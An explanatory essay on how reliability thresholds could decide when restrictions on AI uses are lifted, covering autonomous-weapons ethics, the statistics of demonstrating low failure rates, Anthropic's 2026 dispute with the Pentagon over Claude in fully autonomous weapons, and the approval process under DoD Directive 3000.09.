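# Reliability thresholds for lifting restrictions on AI uses

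## What it means to make a restriction depend on reliability

Governments, regulators and companies forbid some uses of AI and allow others only under human supervision, often simply because AI systems make mistakes and in some settings a mistake can kill. This is the main reason for requiring a doctor to approve every prescription an AI writes, or a person to sit ready to take the wheel of a self-driving car. Other reasons for restrictions include privacy, fairness, jobs and a sense that certain decisions belong to people.

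A *contingent restriction* is a limit on a use of AI imposed only because the system currently makes errors too often. Engineers may reduce the errors, so the restriction should not be permanent, and someone has to decide when to lift it. The *reliability threshold* is the failure rate at which it should be lifted, given a stated level of confidence and stated conditions of use.

A restriction depends on reliability if it would have no point for a system that never erred. Evidence can settle a dispute over such a restriction, because the dispute is about error rates, but no test result can settle one over a restriction that would still have a point. Many restrictions have several grounds, and each ground has to be considered separately.

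Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School ran a survey close to this test, summarised in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. They asked 2,357 American adults to rate a sample of 940 occupations twice, first with AI as it is and then with an imagined AI that does the job better than people and costs less. The share of occupations for which respondents supported automation rose from 30% to 58%, but clergy, childcare workers and therapists stayed off limits. The survey didn't specify a flawless AI, and the rise combines the effects of reliability and price. Still, it suggests that much resistance to AI depends on its current performance and price, and that some does not.

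### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Armed forces already have such weapons and typically use them against missiles, radars or warships, mostly where no civilians are present and almost always with an operator who can intervene, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The current dispute is about loosening those conditions, and above all about letting such weapons attack people.

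The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) sorts the objections much as the test does. Some concern the limits of present technology. Others are "independent of technological capability", and the main one of these is about human agency. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon gives it a target description and an area to search, without knowing which vehicle it will hit, where, or when. Nobody forms an intention about that particular attack, and this would still be true if the weapon classified targets perfectly.

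The objection from dignity has the same structure. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that killing respects human worth only if whoever kills can understand what a life is worth, and that a machine cannot. The concern would remain, in the report's words, "even if autonomous weapons systems could feasibly make no errors in outcomes", so it does not depend on how reliable the weapons are.

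Much of the same report is about accuracy, however. Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine could read a suspect's intentions, tell a fighter without a uniform from a civilian, or weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and finds it implausible that any machine ever will. This is a forecast. If it is right, a restriction based on it will last forever, but it is still a contingent restriction. The complaint that victims would have no legal remedy also depends on error more than it first appears to, because a weapon that never killed unlawfully would leave no such victims. (Moral responsibility is different. On the view that the ICRC reports, it requires a direct link between the commander's intent and the outcome, and accuracy does not supply one.)

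Rosert and Sauer point out in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that campaigners take a risk when they base the case for a ban on accuracy. If the objection is that the weapons cannot tell civilians from combatants, the weapons become acceptable once people believe they can. Rosert and Sauer would instead make dignity the main argument.

The ICRC's 2026 paper argues from law rather than ethics, and its two proposed bans depend on reliability to different degrees. The first would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, so it would no longer cover a weapon whose behaviour became predictable enough. The second would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. One argument for it is that a person's legal status can change moments before a strike, though a good enough sensor might detect the change. The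 other is that the law requires humans to judge whether an attack is lawful and does not let them delegate that judgement, however accurate the weapon is. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) goes further and suggests that even strict compliance with the laws of war could put such weapons at odds with the humanitarian ethos behind those laws.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, makes the whole restriction on autonomous weapons depend on how well they perform. Arkin (2020), in *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, set the threshold at outperforming soldiers "with respect to noncombatant casualties", not perfection. Soldiers kill civilians out of carelessness, anger and fear. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot. Arkin supports a moratorium until developers show that the weapons are safe and effective, and a ban if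 they turn out not to reduce civilian harm. If they do reduce it, he argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, there may be a moral imperative to use them. Arkin (2016), in *Lethal Autonomous Robots and the Plight of the Noncombatant*, compared this argument to Human Rights Watch's own view of precision-guided munitions in cities.

The ICRC answers that the claim of lower civilian risk lacks supporting evidence and depends heavily on context. A precise weapon doesn't help when the information about the target is wrong. This is a fair reply to Arkin's prediction, but not to his conditional claim that we should use the machines if they do better. On that claim, the two sides are partly concerned with different people. The ICRC says the dignity objection bears especially on combatants, who are lawful targets, while Arkin counts noncombatants. The objection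 would therefore stand even if Arkin were entirely right about civilian deaths, but its holders would have to accept the deaths of some civilians who would have lived if the machines had been used.

Public opinion does not settle which kind of objection dominates. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries. The background to the survey included the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use of its models. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. People who rejected machine killing on principle tended to oppose that use, but this belief was only weakly related to attitudes to military AI in general. The survey measured only opposition on principle, so it cannot show how many opponents would change their minds if the systems had a better safety record.

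### The parts of a threshold

Arkin's threshold specifies a failure (a noncombatant casualty) and a comparator (soldiers), but not a unit of exposure, such as an engagement or a year. Arkin lists the ability to fight over larger areas for longer among the military advantages of robots. An army of robots could therefore kill fewer civilians than soldiers do per engagement, but more per year.

A usable threshold has eight parts. The table shows them for an invented case, used throughout the rest of this section, in which software checks chest X-rays for a serious disease and a rule requires a specialist to read every image too.

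| Part | What it fixes | In the X-ray example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Which outcomes count | A case of the disease that the software clears as healthy |
| Unit of exposure | Failures per what | Per patient scanned |
| Number | The highest acceptable rate | 6.2 per 10,000 (derived below) |
| Confidence | How sure the evidence must make us | 95% |
| Operational profile | The mix of situations in real use, and how often each occurs | Ordinary clinics, where 1% of patients have the disease |
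| Comparator | What the error rate is judged against | An average specialist, who misses 5 sick patients in 100 |
| Certifier | Whose finding lifts the restriction | The national medical regulator |
| Trigger for withdrawal | What record in use brings the restriction back | 12 confirmed misses among 10,000 patients |

Some of these choices matter more than they seem to. Replacing "an average specialist" with "a careful specialist who is not tired" may halve the acceptable rate with no change to the software. The trigger has to be above the threshold because counts vary by chance. Software that misses an average of 6.2 patients per 10,000 will miss 12 or more in about one of every forty batches of 10,000. A failure rate also means very little without a confidence level. After five successes in five trials, an engineer can report a failure rate of at most 13% with 50% confidence, or at most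 45% with 95% confidence.

### Getting the number from costs

The reliability threshold can be set by comparing harms. A restriction causes delay and expense and leaves some people without the service, and the humans who work under it also make mistakes. It makes sense to lift the restriction when the expected harm from the system's errors falls below the harm of keeping the restriction.

Let *p* be the system's failure rate per case, *q* the failure rate while the restriction stands, *H* the harm from one failure, and *D* the average harm per case that the restriction itself causes. Keeping the restriction costs *qH* + *D* per case, and lifting it costs *pH*. So lifting is better when

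*p* < *q* + *D*/*H*.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 X-ray patients have the disease. The specialist misses 5 of them, and each missed patient loses 500 days of healthy life, for a total of 2,500 days. Waiting for the specialist also delays treatment, and each of the 100 sick patients loses 10 days as a result, which adds 1,000. Patients therefore lose 3,500 days under the restriction, the same number they would lose if the software worked alone and missed 7 of them. If the software misses fewer than 7, it does less harm than the restriction, even if it misses 6, one more than the specialist.

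The extra allowance, *D*/*H*, shrinks as failures get worse. If each miss lost 5,000 days instead of 500, the break-even point would be 5.2 misses, just above the specialist's 5. Where a failure is a disaster and waiting does little harm, the AI has to be about as reliable as the comparator to break even.

Arkin's argument has this form but counts only civilian deaths. Once the machine causes them at a lower rate than humans do, keeping the restriction means more civilians die, which is the basis for his "moral imperative". The objection from dignity cannot be included in the sum as a very large *H*, because people who hold it deny that dignity can be traded off at all. Even for people who accept trade-offs, the sum has a problem because it ignores who suffers the harm, and a system can lower the total while shifting errors onto a smaller group.

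### Sensitivity and specificity

The software can also make a second kind of mistake, by raising a false alarm over a healthy patient. *Sensitivity* is the share of sick patients whom a test flags, and *specificity* is the share of healthy patients whom it clears. Making a given system raise alarms more readily usually increases its sensitivity but lowers its specificity, and vice versa.

Suppose each false alarm loses a patient one day to a follow-up scan. The specialist has a specificity of 99%, so he or she wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 healthy patients. The software, at 95%, wrongly flags 495. Once false alarms are counted, patients lose 3,599 days under the restriction and 495 days to the software's false alarms. The software can therefore miss 6.2 patients, rather than 7, before it loses as many days as the restriction. This is the number in the table, and it corresponds to a sensitivity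 of about 93.8%.

When a test looks for something rare, the chance that a positive result is correct depends more on specificity than on sensitivity. *The First Positive* gives the example of a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. If the test never gives a false alarm, everyone who tests positive has the condition. If it gives one false alarm per 13,000 healthy people, only 4.9% of those who test positive have it. If sensitivity also drops from 100% to 90%, that figure falls only to 4.5%.

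The same arithmetic applies to weapons. If a crowd of 1,000 people contains one fighter, a targeting system that always recognises the fighter and has a specificity of 99% will also mark about ten civilians. In a stretch of sea with no civilians, the same system cannot make this error, which helps explain why armed forces have mostly limited such weapons to places like that.

### What a clean record proves

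Suppose a certifier runs *n* trials and sees no failures. The true failure rate is probably not zero. The *upper confidence bound* is the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at a chosen confidence level, usually 95%.

If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This result is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever a report gives a complication rate of zero, and recommended it for *n* above 30. A surgeon with 100 operations and no complications has shown only that the complication rate is probably below 3%. Industry also relies on such bounds. ASTM's *Standard Practice for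 Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2009) covers samples in which inspectors found no defects.

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*. So after a single failure, the certifier needs nearly 60% more trials to support the same claim.

In the X-ray example, the software may miss at most 6.2% of sick patients. By the rule of three, testing it on 49 sick patients with no misses would be enough to show this, which at 1% prevalence means scanning about 4,900 people. But a trial this small would usually fail good software. Software that really misses 3% of sick patients, and so beats the specialist, would have no misses among 49 only 22% of the time. *Reliability Demonstration Plans*, a chapter from a defence reliability manual, explains that every test risks passing bad equipment and failing good equipment, and that a longer test reduces both risks but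 only an infinitely long one would remove them. With 500 sick patients and up to 21 misses allowed, the same software passes about 95% of the time, while software at the 6.2% limit still passes less than 5% of the time. Longer tests become impractical when the permitted failure rate is very low, since showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure.

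The upper bound suits a certifier who wants to be hard to fool, but using it as the failure rate when weighing a restriction's harms and benefits overstates the expected harm of lifting the restriction. A restriction kept on that basis may do more harm than it prevents. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such caution can backfire in later decision calculations, and recommends using the whole range of plausible rates, weighted by everything already known. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound is 0.3%. An analyst who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would now expect a rate of about 0.1%, and another common starting assumption gives about 0.05%.

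All of this holds only if the trials are drawn from the operational profile. A system has a separate failure rate for each kind of case, and its overall rate is the average of these, weighted by how often each kind occurs. Human Rights Watch cites a study of three commercial face-analysis programs that guessed people's gender. Their error rates for light-skinned men were never worse than 0.8%, while two of the three were wrong more than 34% of the time for darker-skinned women. If the rates are 0.8% and 34%, a test set with nine light-skinned men for every darker-skinned woman gives an overall error of about 4%, and an even split gives about 17%. A certifier could run a million trials on the first set and get a very tight bound on the overall error rate, but that bound wouldn't apply to uses with a different mix of people.

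A developer might test a system on 49 known patients from a hospital ward because that is easier than scanning 4,900 people to find 49 sick ones. Those patients are likely to have advanced disease that is easy to see, so a perfect score would be weak evidence of how well the system detects the early cases that clinics send. Repeated trials on near-identical cases are also weak evidence because they are not independent. A thousand images of one patient are much closer to one trial than to a thousand. In war, the profile also shifts in response to the weapon, since fighters who learn what the sensors detect will change their appearance.

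## Anthropic's refusal to let Claude power fully autonomous weapons

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its language model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons, mainly because such models were not yet reliable enough. The Department of War, as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, responded by declaring the company a risk to national security. The restriction depended largely on Claude's reliability, but Anthropic did not specify how reliable the model would have to become before the restriction could end.

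### From contract terms to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave the Department of Defense looser terms than it gave commercial customers, and by January 2026 these allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They still excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could not enforce these exclusions technically or see what the Department asked Claude to do.

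In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, argued from hypothetical cases. He later described them on a podcast, which SecurityWeek covered in *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. In one, a Chinese hypersonic missile leaves the United States 90 seconds to respond. A human operator might not be able to pick out the target by eye, he argued, while an automatic counterattack would carry little risk because it would happen in space. In another, a laser shoots down drones above a base full of sleeping soldiers.

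By Michael's account, Anthropic offered an exception for the missile and another for a drone swarm. He rejected this approach because he could not predict everything the military might want to do with AI over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account.

Michael's missile and laser examples both involve weapons used where there are few civilians to hit by mistake. As far as the published accounts show, the parties argued over a list of uses. They could instead have agreed on a failure rate for a stated operational profile, and any later use that met it would have qualified, even if no one had foreseen that use.

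On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance* quotes his memo as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend.) Like the previous section, this compares the harm from errors with the harm from a restriction, but the quoted passage gives no figure for either.

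Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

### The grounds for refusing

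Amodei refused on 26 February. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gave quite different reasons for the two exclusions.

He wrote that mass domestic surveillance "is incompatible with democratic values". The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine those records into a full picture of anyone's life. Greater reliability would strengthen this objection, because a better system would produce a fuller picture. In the private talks, Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, a problem that a better model could fix.

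Amodei refused to supply Claude for fully autonomous weapons, meaning those with no human in the loop, because "today" frontier AI systems (the most capable models) are "simply not reliable enough". He did not object in principle to machines killing people. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and thought that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". A restriction based only on unreliability would lose its justification once the systems became reliable enough.

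But he also wrote that, without proper oversight, such weapons cannot be relied on to show the critical judgement of trained troops, and that they need guardrails "which don't exist today". He did not describe the guardrails, and whether more reliable weapons would still need them depends on their purpose. A weapon that almost never erred would hardly need guardrails meant to catch mistakes, such as a way for a person to abort an attack. But greater reliability makes guardrails against misuse more necessary, because soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd of protesters, while a perfectly obedient weapon would carry it out.

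Amodei probably had both purposes in mind. In an essay published in January, which the district court describes, he called for guardrails on surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism", which is a concern about misuse. So a flawless Claude would resolve the objection about reliability, but part of the objection about oversight would remain until someone put the guardrails in place. Some of them may have to be laws or institutions rather than software.

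Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity should in many cases hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. In November Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Shooting down a missile looks like a task, and reliability is the natural test for it. An army of autonomous weapons that a leader could turn on the population is closer to governing society, however accurate each weapon may be.

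### The missing threshold

Amodei's statement includes almost none of the eight parts of a usable threshold. He gave no failure rate, confidence level or test, and did not say who would decide that the models were good enough. His reference to trained troops comes closest to a comparator, but he did not say that a weapon must match their error rate, or which errors would count. He also wrote that Anthropic would not knowingly provide a product that "puts America's warfighters and civilians at risk". Read literally, this would rule out every weapon, so it cannot serve as a threshold either.

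Amodei said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Department on research to make the systems more reliable, and that the Department had not accepted the offer.

Later descriptions of the dispute do not give a reliability threshold either. The district court's account of three months of emails between Amodei and Michael includes no failure rate. Michael said in March that the military was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk, but in the reported remarks he gave no figure for any level.

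Before the Department approves a new Claude model for operational use, it and outside cloud providers give the model prompts that mimic real tasks and compare its behaviour with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these evaluations, so the Department was already acting as certifier for the uses that Anthropic allowed. The court does not describe a pass mark for selecting and attacking targets.

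Showing that Claude met such a pass mark would have taken extensive testing. If the two sides had agreed on at most one wrongful strike per 1,000 engagements, the Department would have needed about 3,000 realistic, independent trials without a wrongful strike to show with 95% confidence that Claude met the limit, according to the rule of three. Anthropic also periodically replaces Claude with a newly trained model. A clean record for the old model is only indirect evidence about the new one, so the Department would have had to repeat much of the testing each time.

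### The designation and the courts

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation the same day and declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He issued formal designations under two statutes on 3 March, and the Department then gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. Michael had supplied the reasoning in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. On 4 March he nonetheless emailed Amodei about a draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

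Anthropic sued in two courts, one for each statute. Neither had to decide whether Claude was fit to control a weapon.

The district court in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it due process. The statute in that case covers adversaries who might sabotage a system, and undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Department has deployed it. The government also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

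The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, however, ruled against Anthropic on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the second statute is broader. The majority read it to cover the risk that any person, whatever their motive, might manipulate a product to deny its function. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Department cannot keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not aimed the law at a contractor that honestly and openly enforces its restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic could face the same threat.

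The majority's reading does not depend on whether the supplier is right about its product, so a company could correctly judge its model too unreliable for a weapon, refuse to allow that use, and still count as a supply chain risk.

The judges in the majority had also raised Claude's unreliability at the hearing in May. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". They suggested that this unpredictability could justify the government's decision to treat Claude as a risk. Amodei had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of fully autonomous weapons. If unpredictability is the problem, it applies equally to the models that would replace Claude.

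On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* on 20 November that the full court would probably grant the request. At the start of December, only the designation under the broader statute remained in force, because the California court had set aside the other. Other parts of the government had meanwhile kept working with Anthropic. The district court cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department, began deploying the company's Mythos model in the spring.

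### The terms that rival laboratories accepted

Michael said in March that Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. By June the Pentagon was testing models from all three companies as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

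This does not mean that those models will soon be choosing targets. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the Department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. That wording still allows for weapons that pick their own targets, because a person who switches one on is involved. Michael said that he needed a partner who would work with him on autonomous weapons because "someday it'll be real". Under a contract for all lawful uses, the limits on such weapons come from the law and the Pentagon's own approval rules, chiefly Directive 3000.09.

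Amodei's claim was about frontier AI in general, not only Claude. If he was right, the Department can now get equally unreliable models from companies that accepted the broader terms. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of fully autonomous weapons but could not prevent the use of other companies' models in them. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) lists employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, among those who supported the company in court, so some people at rival companies evidently shared its concerns.

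### Who should decide

The Department's position is that military decisions belong to the government. Hegseth told Amodei that the Department had other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, makes the practical argument that commanders cannot be sure what they will be able to do when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. There is also the democratic argument that voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company.

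This criticism is stronger because Anthropic has not named a threshold. If a restriction lasts until the supplier is satisfied, and the supplier states no test, the customer cannot tell what evidence would end it.

Anthropic claimed less than its critics suggest, however. Amodei accepted that the Department makes military decisions and may choose its suppliers, and he offered to help it move to another one. He claimed only a manufacturer's right to decline to sell its product for a use it judges unsafe. In a January email he told Michael that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", not from second-guessing how the Department runs its operations. If Anthropic is a certifier, it is one only for Claude, and finding Claude ready would lift only Anthropic's own restriction.

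Declining to sell can be hard to distinguish from holding a veto. Michael told the court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Under that arrangement, an executive might have had to approve a missile defence while the missile was in the air. A reliability threshold agreed in advance would have avoided the need for such a call. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic sought any say in operations beyond its usage policies.

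Anthropic knew how it had trained Claude and how Claude tended to fail, which the Department may not have known. But Anthropic could not see how the Department used Claude, so it did not know the operational profile. The Department knew the profile and could run its own tests. The rejected offer of joint research matters because setting a threshold would have required both kinds of knowledge.

Both sides also have interests that could bias their judgement. Anthropic told the court that the measures against it, if they stood in full, could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Michael accused the company of using the dispute for publicity, but a refusal this expensive is still fairly good evidence that Anthropic believed what it said about reliability. An announcement that Claude was now reliable enough would deserve much less trust, because a supplier usually makes money by declaring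 its product ready. The Department, as the buyer, wanted the capability, and its strategy put speed first. Michael also held stock in xAI, according to financial disclosures described in The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026).

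## How the Pentagon approves an autonomous weapon

A company that accepts the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms leaves the Pentagon to decide when an AI system is reliable enough for a weapon. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets the rules for that decision and replaced a version from 2012. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not require a person to approve each attack. It allows autonomous weapons, though those outside a few exempt categories must pass two reviews by senior officials.

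The Pentagon has described the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, one official said that under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". Yet the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and sets out how to get one approved.

In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and called for a review every year as AI improves. According to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026), the memorandum also told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while "maintaining rigorous oversight", without specifying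 who would do the overseeing. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how he would limit the risks if a new version shortened testing. The rest of this section describes the 2023 text, which Trump ordered the Pentagon to change and several members of Congress want to write into law.

### Which weapons need senior approval

Whether a weapon needs senior review depends on how the military intends to use it. The directive exempts four kinds of use:

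- **Semi-autonomous weapons**, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. Homing missiles that lock on after launch can qualify, if crews use them in a way that makes it likely that the missile will see only the intended targets.
- **Supervised defence of bases and crewed vehicles, ships or aircraft** against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number for people to handle. The weapon may engage only equipment, not people, and an operator must be able to stop it.
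- **Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels**, with the same limits on targets and the same need for an operator.
- **Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment**, such as jamming a drone's radio link.

The laser in Emil Michael's example, which shoots down drones above a base where soldiers are sleeping, would probably be exempt from review as long as somebody could switch it off. A drone that searches for enemy vehicles on its own would need review, and so would any weapon that chooses which people to attack.

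The exemptions for defence make sense where waiting for a human would lead to deaths and few civilians are nearby. But they depend on what the weapon shoots at, regardless of what lies behind it, so a gun defending a base in the middle of a city is as exempt as one on a ship at sea.

The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or systems that are not weapons. Acquisition rules must require a written record of any decision that a covered weapon is exempt. A working group from several Pentagon offices can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a military service or agency asks.

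### The two reviews

Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before fielding, which means making it available for real operations.

| | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
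| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, training and doctrine allow it |
| Control | The weapon will stay within the time and area that commanders intend, or else stop or ask an operator | Trained operators can understand the controls and have clear procedures for turning functions on and off |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences, and takes account of risks to anyone who is not a target | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in the environment, data or use that could cause failures |
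| Testing | Plans exist to establish reliability under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests assess reliability under those conditions, and have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

For weapons that use AI, both reviews also cover the Department's ethical principles for AI. Under one of these principles, a system should have well-defined uses, and testers should check its safety and effectiveness in those uses throughout its life.

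Before fielding, the officials must verify that tests "assess" the weapon's reliability. A weapon could meet this requirement even if the tests found it unreliable. An official who wanted to reject such a weapon would have to rely on the separate requirement to minimise failures.

These officials are the certifiers, because a weapon that needs review cannot go ahead without their approval. The Pentagon's independent testing office, run by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees realistic trials of major weapons, usually with ordinary troops at the controls. Under the directive, the office sets standards for these trials, approves test plans for the largest programmes and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met the standards. It also has a seat on the working group that supports the reviews, but it is not a certifier because it has no vote in them.

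An approval covers only the use the officials reviewed. A new version needs two new reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures are "substantially" different. This nearly ties the approval to an operational profile, but someone still has to decide whether a retrained AI model is substantially different from the old one.

Any of the four officials who take part in the two reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need", a term the directive does not define. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate rules on testing, so a weapon fielded under a waiver should still go through trials.

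### What counts as sufficient confidence

Under the 2012 directive, testing and training had to "ensure" that a weapon worked as anticipated. The 2023 version requires "sufficient confidence" instead, though its chapter on testing still uses "ensure." The new wording is more realistic, because no number of trials can guarantee that a weapon will work. But the directive doesn't specify a failure rate or a level of confidence.

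If a new drone completes 60 realistic, independent trials without attacking anything it should not, its developer could report a failure rate of at most 4.9% with 95% confidence or at most 1.1% with 50% confidence. An official could call either figure sufficient.

The directive's glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". This does not require the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing. The glossary leaves the officials to decide what level is acceptable.

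Still, the directive comes closer to a usable threshold than Amodei's statement did. It specifies who must certify a weapon, requires testing under realistic conditions and defines the failure that matters most. An *unintended engagement* is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including civilian harm beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. But the directive doesn't set a numerical limit on failures, a unit of exposure over which to count them or a baseline for comparison, and it doesn't specify what record of failures would automatically withdraw approval.

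Its drafters evidently expected somebody to set the number later. The under secretary for research and engineering is supposed to oversee "the establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for the performance of autonomy". It is listed as a research priority, next to the development of new test methods. The same official must oversee the writing of concrete, testable requirements for all the parts of these weapons that do not use AI, and of testable requirements for putting the ethical principles into practice in the parts that do.

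There is a good case against setting one error limit for every weapon. A gun that protects a warship from missiles may fire only a few times in its life, over open sea, and the crew may die if the gun has to wait for permission. A drone that searches a town for vehicles puts civilians at risk on every flight. Because errors and restrictions cause such different harm in these two cases, a limit suitable for the gun would be reckless for the drone. The directive allows for this by calling for testing "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement".

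That argument, however, supports setting many limits rather than none. The Pentagon could make each programme write down its own maximum failure rate and confidence level before testing starts. Without written limits, officials can decide that results are acceptable after seeing them, and one of the three officials who approve fielding is in charge of buying weapons. Members of Congress also cannot tell whether this year's approvals were stricter than last year's. The Pentagon has set numerical limits for simpler weapons, such as the 1% limit on cluster munitions that fail to explode.

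A fixed number also has drawbacks. A programme that can afford only 60 trials cannot prove a failure rate as low as one in a thousand, so a strict rule might keep good weapons out of service for lack of test money, or push developers to count easy trials. These problems would at least be visible, because an official who accepted weaker evidence would have to say so.

### What testers can measure

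Sixty trials also cannot cover every situation. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, four levels of jamming and three densities of civilians make 240 combinations, so at least 180 would go untried. Simulation can run every combination thousands of times, and the directive calls for it, where feasible, when software changes after the first operational trials. But a simulation measures the failure rate only in the simulated world, so if the simulated smoke is thinner than real smoke, more runs will not reveal the error.

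The directive requires weapons to function against "adaptive adversaries", and testers can have a team play the enemy and try to fool the sensors. This shows how well the weapon works against the tricks the team thought of, but those tricks are not a random sample of what a real enemy will do.

Some decisions also lack an agreed right answer. Testers know whether the object in a trial was a tank or a bus, so they can count mistakes in recognising it. But experienced officers can disagree about whether an attack would cause too much civilian harm for its military value. Testers could compare the machine's choices with those of a panel of officers, but this measures agreement with the panel rather than correctness. If two officers typically agree in 90% of cases, a machine that agrees with each of them 90% of the time might be as good as they are, or it might make worse mistakes in the other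 10%.

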